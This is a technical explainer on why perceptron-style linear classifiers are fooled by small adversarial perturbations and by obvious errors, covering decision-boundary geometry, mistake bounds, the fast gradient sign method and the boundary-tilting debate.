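# Why Perceptron-Style Classifiers Are Easy to Fool: Adversarial and Human-Detectable Failures

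## What a weighted-threshold classifier is and what it means to fool one

A weighted-threshold classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each number in the input by a fixed weight, adding up the products and checking whether the total passes a threshold. Textbooks also call it a perceptron, a linear threshold unit or a halfspace. It is one of the oldest tools of machine learning, and engineers use it both alone and as the basic part of neural networks. Classifiers of this family can be very accurate and still fail in two ways. A change too small for a person to notice can reverse their decision, and they can confidently misclassify an input that anyone would find easy.

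The idea came from attempts to describe the brain. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled a nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when enough of its incoming connections are active at once. In their model, a single active inhibitory connection blocked firing outright, and the wiring stayed fixed. In Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958), a unit fired when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory signals reached its threshold, and the units' influence changed with experience. His systems learned by strengthening units that had been active, and did not yet use the error-correction rule now called the perceptron algorithm.

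### One decision and its geometry

The classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and has a list of weights w of the same length and a single number b, called the bias. Its score is w·x + b, or w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Its decision is sign(w·x + b), which is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The score is positive exactly when the weighted sum w·x exceeds −b, so the threshold is −b.

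Suppose a fire alarm has sensors for smoke, humidity and heat, with weights of 2, −1 and 2 and a bias of −3. Humidity has a negative weight because steam from a shower can register as smoke. With readings of 2 for smoke, 1 for humidity and 1 for heat, the score is 4 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 2, and the alarm sounds. If the smoke reading drops to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the score is 1 − 1 + 2 − 3 = −1, and the alarm does not sound.

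The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary. With two inputs it is a straight line, with three a plane, and with more a hyperplane, the flat surface that cuts a space of any dimension in two. The weight vector w stands at right angles to this surface, and the bias shifts the surface without turning it. Moving an input by a distance d straight towards the boundary changes the score by d times the length of w, and no other direction changes it faster. The distance from an input to the boundary is therefore

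|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a correctly classified input this distance is the margin. The alarm's weight vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the readings that set it off lie 2/3, or about 0.67, from the boundary. Doubling all the weights and the bias would double every score and leave every decision and every margin as it was.

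### How the weights come from examples

The perceptron rule finds the weights from labelled examples. Each label y is +1 or −1, and every input has an extra entry that always equals 1, whose weight serves as the bias. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives the rule as follows.

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Take the next example x and compute the sign of w·x.
3. If the sign agrees with the label y, leave the weights alone.
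4. If it disagrees, replace w by w + yx: add the input to the weights when the right answer was +1, subtract it when the right answer was −1.
5. Go on to the next example, and pass through the data again until a whole pass brings no mistake.

Suppose the alarm's readings came from burnt toast, so the right answer was −1. The input with its extra entry is (2, 1, 1, 1), and the current weights are (2, −1, 2, −3). Subtracting the input from the weights gives (0, −2, 1, −4), which lowers the toast's score from 2 to −5. The drop of 7 is the squared length of the input. Every correction moves the score of the misclassified example in the right direction by the squared length of that example's input. It may also make the classifier wrong on an example it had right before, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends.

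Novikoff proved in 1962 that the rule makes a limited number of mistakes if some hyperplane separates the two classes. If every input has length at most R, and some weight vector v of length 1 puts every example on its correct side with a margin of at least γ, the rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of the order or number of examples. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove this by comparing how fast v·w and the length of w can grow. Each correction adds yx to w, which raises v·w by at least γ, so after M corrections v·w is at least Mγ. Each correction raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the rule corrects w only when w·x has the wrong sign or is zero. After M corrections, the length of w is therefore at most R√M. Since v has length 1, v·w cannot exceed the length of w. Hence Mγ ≤ R√M, and M ≤ (R/γ)².

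With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 400 mistakes, whether the classifier has ten inputs or ten million. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the bound does not depend on the dimension. The extra constant entry raises the bound slightly, to (R² + 1)/γ² in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020).

Real data seldom separate so cleanly, and for that case Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a bound of (R/γ + √L)² on the number of corrections. L is a sum over the examples that triggered a correction. Each contributes the amount by which it falls short of the margin γ under a chosen comparison hyperplane, divided by γ.

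These are guarantees about how many mistakes the rule makes while it learns. The γ in them is the margin of the best available hyperplane, but the rule may stop at a quite different one that passes very close to some of the training points, because step 3 does not favor hyperplanes that are farther from the points.

### Related classifiers and networks with layers

Several other classifiers use the same kind of score and flat boundary. Logistic regression turns the score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and is trained by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−yz)) over the training examples. The linear support vector machine uses the separating hyperplane whose nearest training point is as far away as possible. When the classes overlap, it adds a penalty for points that violate the margin. Softmax regression handles many classes by giving each its own weight vector, exponentiating the scores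 and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials, so the class with the highest score gets the highest probability.

In softmax regression, the boundary between any two classes is also flat. Perceptrons with one weight vector per class have mistake bounds similar in form to the two-class bound. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) gives a bound of 2(R² + β)/γ² for a version with an additive margin β, which requires the correct class to outscore the others by a set amount.

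People usually mean the probability in logistic regression when they talk about such a classifier's confidence, and it is easy to misread. The alarm's score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Doubling the weights and the bias raises the probability to 0.98, although the boundary has not moved and the readings are no further from it. This happens because confidence depends on the score, which depends on the length of w as well as the distance to the boundary.

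A single unit can make only one flat cut, a limitation that Minsky and Papert made famous in 1969. Networks get around it by stacking units in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding the next. Petersen and Zech (2025) explain in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that the layers need a non-linear step between them, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive scores unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

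Training such a network starts with a loss function, which is large when the outputs disagree with the labels. Backpropagation computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats both steps many times. This method doesn't work with a hard threshold, because its output is flat on both sides of the jump and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so the gradient can pass through active units.

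A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output is one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Near almost any input, a two-class ReLU network is therefore a single weighted-threshold classifier whose weights apply only in that region.

### Measuring a change

A change counts as small if its size, by a chosen measure, stays within a limit called the perturbation budget. Three measures are common. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single input. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The third measure is the number of inputs changed, which the field treats as a norm although it is not strictly one.

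The fire alarm shows how these budgets differ. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the change, moving the readings from (2, 1, 1) to the boundary takes a length of 0.67. If the budget limits the largest change to any single input, 0.4 is enough: smoke falls to 1.6, humidity rises to 1.4, heat falls to 0.6, and the score is 3.2 − 1.4 + 1.2 − 3 = 0. If the budget limits the number of inputs changed, lowering smoke from 2 to 1 is enough. In each case, a slightly larger change in the same direction silences the alarm.

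Researchers choose the measure to suit the setting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the maximum norm. They reasoned that because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, and so discard differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not react to a change smaller than that in every pixel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, minimised the Euclidean length. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, altered one randomly chosen pixel or a small set of pixels. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. In an image of 784 pixels, for example, a maximum-norm budget of 0.25 permits a change of Euclidean length 0.25 × √784 = 7.

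### Two kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong even though the correct answer is the same. Petersen and Zech define this precisely using a "ground-truth classifier", which stands for the judgement of a human observer. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example to x if it meets three conditions: x′ differs from x by no more than the limit; the ground truth puts both in the same meaningful class; and the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly. The second condition rules out changes that alter the correct answer, such as repainting a 3 until it is a 7, since a classifier that then answers 7 has made no mistake.

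Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. They took AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into object classes, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a label they chose. Photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly came out as "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The printed examples were selected at random, so they were not hand-picked.

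A human-detectable failure is a mistake that a person would recognise at once on seeing the input. It can happen without an attacker altering that input. In October 2025, outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, software that searches camera footage for firearms allegedly mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software estimates how likely a threat is and sends alerts that meet a set threshold to monitoring staff. Four teenagers say that police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed them, even though the alert had already been cancelled. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that their lawsuit also accuses school officials of using the technology without protocols against false alerts. The harm thus had two causes, the classifier's error and the failure to act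 on the cancellation, but only the first is a classifier failure.

Rubbish inputs, which belong to none of the classes, also produce human-detectable failures. Petersen and Zech's ground truth has a third label, zero, for nonsense such as pure noise, but the trained classifier can output only +1 or −1. If the alarm's smoke sensor breaks and sticks at 50, the classifier computes a score of 98 and a probability of fire equal to 1 to dozens of decimal places. An engineer who saw the reading would recognize that the sensor was broken and replace it.

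The two kinds of failure overlap. Anyone who saw an altered photograph next to the label "ostrich" would know that the label was wrong. But a person who checks only the inputs has no reason to reject the picture, because they can't see the alteration.

### Why test accuracy reveals neither

People usually judge a classifier by running it on a test set of labelled examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. The share of correct answers estimates how often the classifier will be right on further examples from that source. An adversarial example is one that somebody has searched for rather than drawn from that source.

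Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 using a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, it misclassified 99%. People can still easily read digits altered that much.

A classifier with higher test accuracy can be easier to fool, at least by one measure. Szegedy and colleagues measured, for several digit classifiers, the average distortion per pixel that brought accuracy on the training images down to zero. A small network with a test error of 1.64% needed a distortion of 0.058, while a linear softmax classifier, deliberately weakened by a heavy penalty on large weights until its test error reached 20%, needed 0.14.

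Adding random noise to the images does not expose the problem either. The same small network made no errors on those images when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the tailored changes. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random changes almost never point in the direction that fools the network.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare but lie close to nearly every test case, as the rational numbers do among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a toy classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect test score even though there are errors arbitrarily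 close to every number. The example shows that this combination is logically possible, but it does not describe a weighted-threshold classifier well. Such a classifier gives the same answer to every input on one side of its boundary, so its errors cannot be scattered in this way.

Petersen and Zech give a closer example, in which all the data lie along a horizontal line, with positive examples to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, and the true answer depends only on horizontal position. A boundary that passes through zero but runs almost along the line still classifies every example correctly. An input one unit to the right of zero may then lie only 0.1 from the boundary, and a nearly vertical nudge of slightly more than 0.1 reverses the decision without changing the right answer. No test set drawn from the line, however large, could reveal the fault. Goodfellow and colleagues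 compared classifiers of this sort to "a Potemkin village" because they work well on natural data but are exposed as fake on other inputs. They concluded that such models have not learned the true concepts behind the labels, which is a stronger claim than the error rates alone can support.

Human-detectable failures stay hidden for more ordinary reasons. Accuracy counts every error equally, so misreading a scrawl that two people would read differently counts as much as misreading a clear 3, and an error rate of 1.6% doesn't show which kind of mistake the classifier made. A test set also contains only what its makers collected, which usually leaves out noise, broken sensors, objects from outside the listed classes, and lighting and camera angles that nobody thought to include. The difference between the inputs a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use is called distribution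 shift, and a test set from the same source as the training data excludes it by design.

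## How many small changes add up to a reversed decision

The score of a weighted-threshold classifier is a sum, so changing one input moves the score by the change times that input's weight, regardless of the other inputs. Adding changes η = (η₁, …, ηₙ) to the input x makes the score w·x + b + w·η. The decision flips when w·η has the opposite sign to the original score and is larger in magnitude. With thousands of inputs, w·η can be large even when each ηᵢ is tiny.

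### The smallest change that works

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. Changing an input with weight wᵢ by the full ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε|wᵢ|, the most that input can contribute. The attacker can do this to every input at once, so the largest possible total shift is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), written ε‖w‖₁.

If the straight-line length of the change is instead limited to ε, the best attack moves the input straight toward the boundary, changing each input value in proportion to its weight. This shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. If the sum of the absolute changes is limited to ε, the best attack changes only the input value with the largest absolute weight, because changing value i by one unit shifts the score by |wᵢ|. The total shift is then ε times the largest absolute weight.

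Under all these budgets the push is ε times some measure of the size of w. Mathematicians call that measure the dual norm of the norm that defines the budget. The smallest change that brings an input to the boundary is therefore

|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this for a family of norms that includes these three. For the fire alarm, the three measures of w are 5, 3 and 2. Dividing the score of 2 by each gives the changes of 0.4, 0.67 and 1 worked out earlier.

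Suppose an attack is limited by the number of inputs it can alter. If any input has a nonzero weight and can take any value, changing that one input is enough to reverse the decision. If inputs have a limited range, the attacker ranks them by how much each could shift the score, then changes them in that order, largest first, until the decision flips.

### Why the fast gradient sign method is exact here

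The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each input, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The method moves every input by the same amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient).

In logistic regression the loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), where z is the score and y the correct label, and its gradient with respect to x is −y·w / (1 + e^(yz)). The denominator is always positive, so the sign of each entry is −y times the sign of the matching weight. The method therefore shifts each input by ε, opposite to the sign of its weight when the correct label is +1 and in the same direction as that sign when the label is −1. This lowers yz by ε‖w‖₁, the largest drop that any change of at most ε per input can cause in a linear model. In a network with several layers, the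 gradient changes as the input moves, so a single step only approximates the worst change.

### A worked example with ten inputs

Karpathy's *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) gives an example small enough to check by hand. All the weights are +1 or −1 and the bias is zero.

| Position | Weight | Input | Product | Altered input | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
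| 2nd | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5th | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6th | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 7th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8th | 1 | −4 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 9th | −1 | 5 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 10th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score | | | −3 | | 2 |

The original score of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% that the input belongs to class 1. Moving each of the ten inputs by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. By the formula, the score reaches the boundary when each input changes by 3/10 = 0.3.

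Karpathy then did the same to photographs. He trained a softmax classifier directly on the pixels of 1.2 million images, each shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, or about 12,000 inputs. Adding a small fraction of the goldfish weights to a picture changed its label to "goldfish" but barely changed how it looked. His classifier was right only about 3% of the time across 1,000 classes, so the demonstration illustrates the arithmetic better than the failure of a good classifier.

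### Chosen changes and random changes

An election shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the changes. Suppose 10,000 people each vote +1 or −1 at random and the majority wins. This is a weighted-threshold classifier with every weight equal to 1 and a bias of 0. The vote total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100.

Reversing one vote changes the total by 2. Someone who sees the ballots and reverses 50 votes from the winning side changes the total by 100, which overturns any result where the winner led by less than 100. The lead is below 100, or one standard deviation, about 68% of the time, so reversing half a percent of the votes overturns about 68% of results.

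Now suppose a faulty machine reverses each vote with probability 0.5%. It also reverses 50 votes on average, but some reversals help the winner and others help the loser, so they largely cancel. The net change in the total has a standard deviation of only 2√50, or about 14. If the machine reverses each vote with probability p, the totals before and after have a correlation of 1 − 2p. Two bell-curve quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so for a large electorate the chance that the result changes is arccos(1 − 2p)/π. With p = 0.005, this is about 4.5%. To overturn 68% of results, the machine would have to reverse about 77% of the votes.

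The same cancellation protects classifiers with continuous inputs from random noise. The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so for a random direction the squared component along any axis, including w, averages 1/d. If an input changes by a Euclidean length r in a random direction, the part of the change along w is therefore typically about r/√d, while a deliberately chosen change of the same length can lie entirely along w. Random noise has to be about √d times as long to have the same effect on the score.

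Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove upper and lower bounds of this order for every linear classifier and test them on real digits. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. Its test error was 7%. The average distance from an image to the boundary was 0.08, compared with 0.72 to the nearest image of the other digit. Random noise had to reach a length of 0.97 before it changed 1% of the decisions. In theory, noise of length r moves the score by an amount with a standard deviation of r‖w‖/√d, and a bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on a given side 1% of the time. For images of 784 pixels, this predicts that the ratio of the noise length to the boundary distance should be about 28/2.33, or 12. The measured ratio, 0.97/0.08, is also about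 12.

The gap between random and worst-case changes depends on the norm and on how the weights are spread. If every input moves by +ε or −ε at random, the change in the classifier's score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, while the most damaging choice of signs changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √d when all weights have the same size, about 0.8√d when w points in a random direction, and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. In the last case only one sign matters, and random noise matches it half the time. Franceschi and colleagues derive the general version of this ratio. They tested it on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and it closely predicted the tolerable amount of random noise for every norm they tried.

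An attacker does not need to control every direction. In *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), the attacker can combine only m randomly drawn directions but can choose the most effective combination. For a linear classifier with d inputs, the change must then be about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With 10,000 inputs, random noise must be about 100 times that distance, but an attacker who controls 100 random directions needs a change of only about 10 times the distance.

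### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples don't require extreme non-linearity, which people had suspected was the cause when Szegedy and colleagues found such examples in deep networks. If the weights have an average size of m and there are n inputs, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to n, while the largest change to any single input stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent picture), because the model responds to whichever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger.

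The main evidence on linear models in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s, whose error rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by up to 0.25. The attack is exact for this model, so no other attack within that limit could raise the error further. The 99% error also means that nearly all the digits had scores smaller than 0.25‖w‖₁. The attack used a single pattern, the signs of the weights, which it added to every image of one digit and subtracted from every image of the other.

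A softmax classifier for all ten digits did no better, with an error rate of 99.9% under the same budget and an average confidence of 79.3% in its answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the size of the budget is justified because these images are almost purely black and white. A pixel that moves by 0.25 is still closer to its old colour than to the opposite one.

### The objection that the ordinary score grows too

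Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this argument unconvincing. They pointed out that the shift w·η grows with the number of inputs, but so does w·x, as long as the typical sizes of weights and pixels stay the same. The ratio of the two therefore stays constant, and the extra inputs don't help an attacker.

They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added slight random noise to both sets of images. Linear support vector machines had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both changes come to about 0.16 per pixel (4.6/28 and 31/200). The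 digits looked equally altered at both sizes.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity obtained much the same result with logistic regression on images of 3s and 7s at four sizes from 10 × 10 to 36 × 36. When they divided the distance to the boundary by √n and scaled the penalty on large weights to match, the resulting distances hardly differed between sizes.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. It gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, and a person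 would also call that picture halfway between the classes. Pushing further produces a picture that plainly belongs to the other class. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough by themselves to produce adversarial examples.

They also criticised the digit example. The changes that fool a linear model on 3s and 7s are easy to see and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs are invisible and look like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had described the digit pattern as not readily recognisable, so the two papers disagree about what the same picture looks like. Still, the changes do differ in visibility, and a theory that covers only the digits does not explain the photographs.

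### When the attack outgrows the score

If an attacker can change every input by up to the same amount, that amount must be at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ to reach the decision boundary. If the weights keep roughly the same size as inputs are added, ‖w‖₁ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Adding inputs therefore helps the attacker only if the size of the score, |w·x + b|, grows more slowly than n.

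A score can grow much more slowly than that and still give accurate decisions. Accuracy requires a score that is large compared with its random fluctuations, which grow only as √n when the noise in different inputs is independent. The table assumes that every weight is +1 or −1 and that every input carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. It compares a problem in which the evidence per input stays constant as inputs are added with one in which it gets weaker.

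| Number of inputs | Fluctuation of the score | Score, steady evidence | Change per input that cancels it | Score, fading evidence | Change per input that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 0.003 |

With fading evidence, the average score stays three standard deviations from the threshold however many inputs there are, so the error rate stays at about 0.1%. A classifier with 100 inputs and one with a million would therefore do equally well on a test set, but an attacker could defeat the second by changing each input only a hundredth as much.

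Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are an example of steady evidence, because interpolation mostly copies what neighbouring pixels already contain. If each pixel becomes k copies and each copy gets 1/k of the old weight, the score and ‖w‖₁ stay the same, and so does the smallest per-pixel change that reverses the decision. The experiment refutes the claim that more inputs always make a classifier easier to fool, but it could hardly have shown what happens when the new inputs add many weak clues of their own.

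The share of votes an attacker must reverse to overturn an election depends on how the lead grows with the electorate. When n voters choose at random, the typical lead grows as √n. Overturning 68% of results then takes 50 chosen votes (0.5%) in an electorate of 10,000, but only 500 (0.05%) in an electorate of a million. The faulty machine still overturns 4.5% of results in the larger electorate. If 60% of voters favour one side, however, the lead is a fifth of the electorate, and an attacker has to reverse a tenth of the votes in either electorate.

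Fawzi and colleagues (2015) give an example in which the evidence in each pixel fades as the image grows. Their images have d pixels and show a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal class, by an amount a. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can classify the images perfectly by their total brightness for any a above zero. Fawzi and colleagues set a to 0.1/√d, which keeps the distance to the boundary at 0.1 for every image size. An attacker must therefore shift each pixel by 0.02 in a 5 × 5 image, but by only 0.002 in a 50 × 50 image. At the larger size, random noise must be at least 15 times as long as the attack to change the decision. They also prove that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on these images has a larger average distance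 to the boundary, so better training would not help.

*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) derives the general rule for two classes that form bell-shaped clouds. Let the centre of each class lie at a distance μ from the midpoint between them, and let each of an input's d values have noise σ. The best possible error rate depends only on μ/σ and is about 0.1% when that ratio is 3. The noise across the whole input has a typical length of σ√d, so a change of length 0.3σ√d is hard to notice against it. To resist such a change, the classifier needs μ/σ to be well above 0.3√d. With d = 361 and μ/σ = 4, the best linear classifier errs on 0.003% of ordinary inputs, but an attack of length 0.3σ√d (about 5.7σ) raises its error rate to about 96%.

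Photographs seem to lie between the extremes, based on one test of deep networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used the same pictures at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, a 39-fold increase in inputs. Over that range, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. The arithmetic for linear models predicts no fall if the evidence stays steady, and a 39-fold fall if it fades as in the table. The paper leaves open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

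### When a reversed decision is also a mistake

The formula gives the smallest change that reverses a decision, but a reversal is an error only if the right answer has stayed the same. If the classifier's job is to count the ballots it receives, it makes no mistake by counting the altered ones. But if the votes are reports from 10,000 sensors about whether a building is on fire, altering 50 reports does not change whether there is a fire, so the reversed decision is wrong.

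Shi and Ding's 96% should be read with the same care. In their illustration, the inputs form a 19 × 19 grid, and the two classes differ only in the central cell, which tends to be white in one and black in the other. The best classifier gives weight to that cell alone, so an attack has to repaint it, and a person would then agree with the new label. They therefore define a "strong-adversarial" example, in which the change along the true difference between the classes has a separate, tighter limit. If that limit is 1.2σ, the best classifier's error under attack is only about 0.3%, because changes to the other 360 cells don't affect it. The support vector machine that Shi and Ding trained gave some weight to those irrelevant cells, so a change that left the central cell almost alone could still fool it. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*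 (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) makes a similar distinction, using an error measure that counts only attacks that preserve the true label. By this measure, models with very many parameters can be more or less vulnerable depending on the norm and the setting.

Petersen and Zech express the distinction as a condition on two boundaries, the classifier's and the true one. Suppose both are flat and pass through the origin, and their weight vectors make an angle θ. An attacker who moves an input a distance t straight towards the classifier's boundary brings it closer to the true boundary by at most t·|cos θ|. If t is just enough to cross the classifier's boundary and t·|cos θ| is less than the input's distance from the true one, the result is an adversarial example. For example, at an angle of 60°, an input that lies 1 from the classifier's boundary has an adversarial example if it lies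 more than about 0.5 from the true boundary. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, the two boundaries coincide, so any change that crosses one crosses the other. In the line images, the classifier's answer depends on brightness while the right answer depends on orientation, and a faint change in brightness crosses only the classifier's boundary.

When there are many inputs, few of the possible boundaries lie far from the data. Megyeri and colleagues consider a boundary through the origin whose weights are +1 or −1 at random, and measure its distance from the point (1, 1, …, 1). The average distance stays near 0.8 however many inputs there are. The boundary with all weights equal to 1 lies √n from the same point, which is 100 when there are 10,000 inputs. Whether a classifier ends up with such a distant boundary depends on how training chooses its weights.

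## Why training places the boundary close to the data

The usual losses decrease as a classifier's scores for correct answers grow. Larger weights can raise these scores without moving the boundary, so training does little to keep it far from the data. Many accurate boundaries also pass close to ordinary data, because the data barely vary in some directions and a boundary can tilt far in those directions without crossing many examples. Labels correlate with many faint patterns, and a classifier that adds these up can be more accurate than one that ignores them.

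### Leaning in a direction the data hardly use

Tanay and Griffin measured how far a boundary leans by comparing it with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training inputs of each class and gives a new input the label of the closer average. The nearest-centroid boundary lies halfway between the two averages, and its weight vector points from one average to the other. The deviation angle δ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and the nearest-centroid weight vector. If the averages are 2m apart and the classifier's boundary passes through their midpoint, each average lies m·cos δ from the boundary. This distance is m when δ is 0°, half of m at 60° and less than a fiftieth of m at 89°.

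They chose the nearest-centroid classifier as the baseline by considering each input's mirror image, the point directly across the boundary and equally far from it. They reasoned that if a classifier has no adversarial examples, the mirror images of one class should be exactly the inputs of the other. The two class averages must then be mirror images too, and only the nearest-centroid boundary has that property. By this strict standard, every other linear classifier must have adversarial examples, and the nearest-centroid classifier may still have some.

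A boundary can lean far from this baseline and still give almost the same answers. Suppose the data vary mainly along one direction, with coordinate p, and much less along a direction at right angles to it, with coordinate q. If the weight vector has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the first direction, and the bias is zero, the score is

p·cos θ + q·sin θ.

If q is zero for every input, as in the earlier example of data along a line, increasing θ towards 90° moves the boundary closer to every input without changing any decision.

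If q varies slightly, a few decisions change. For bell-shaped data centred on the boundary, the share that changes when the angle goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

(arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)) / π,

where r is the standard deviation of q divided by that of p. In Tanay and Griffin's example r is 0.001 and the angle goes from 9° to 81°, which changes only 0.2% of decisions. The same lean cuts the distance to the boundary to about a sixth for nearly every input. An input at p = 1 and q = 0 now lies 0.16 from the boundary, and the shortest push across it runs almost entirely along q. That push is about 150 times the data's usual spread in that direction.

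High-dimensional data have many directions of this kind. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space, which leaves d − k directions off the surface. A classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still mislabel points just off it. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how to create this fault deliberately in a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s. The outer pixels of these images are always blank, so putting weight on them does not affect how the classifier labels natural digits. Increasing the classifier's weight in such a direction made it easier to fool without changing its accuracy on natural digits.

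### How training comes to lean

Each step of gradient descent, like each correction of the perceptron rule, adds or subtracts multiples of the training inputs, so training adds no weight in a completely flat direction, such as a pixel that is blank in every input. But if the inputs vary even slightly in a direction, training can use that variation to fit individual examples.

Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this with their black-and-white images, on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and kept the labels. Any classifier will on average get half of the new noise images wrong, so its expected error rate on new images cannot be below 2.5%. A support vector machine that was allowed to misclassify some training images had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3°. When they required it to classify every training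 image correctly, the angle rose to about 87°, because it used faint accidental differences between the noise images to separate them. Changes that looked like faint noise could now fool it, although it was still linear and had the same number of inputs.

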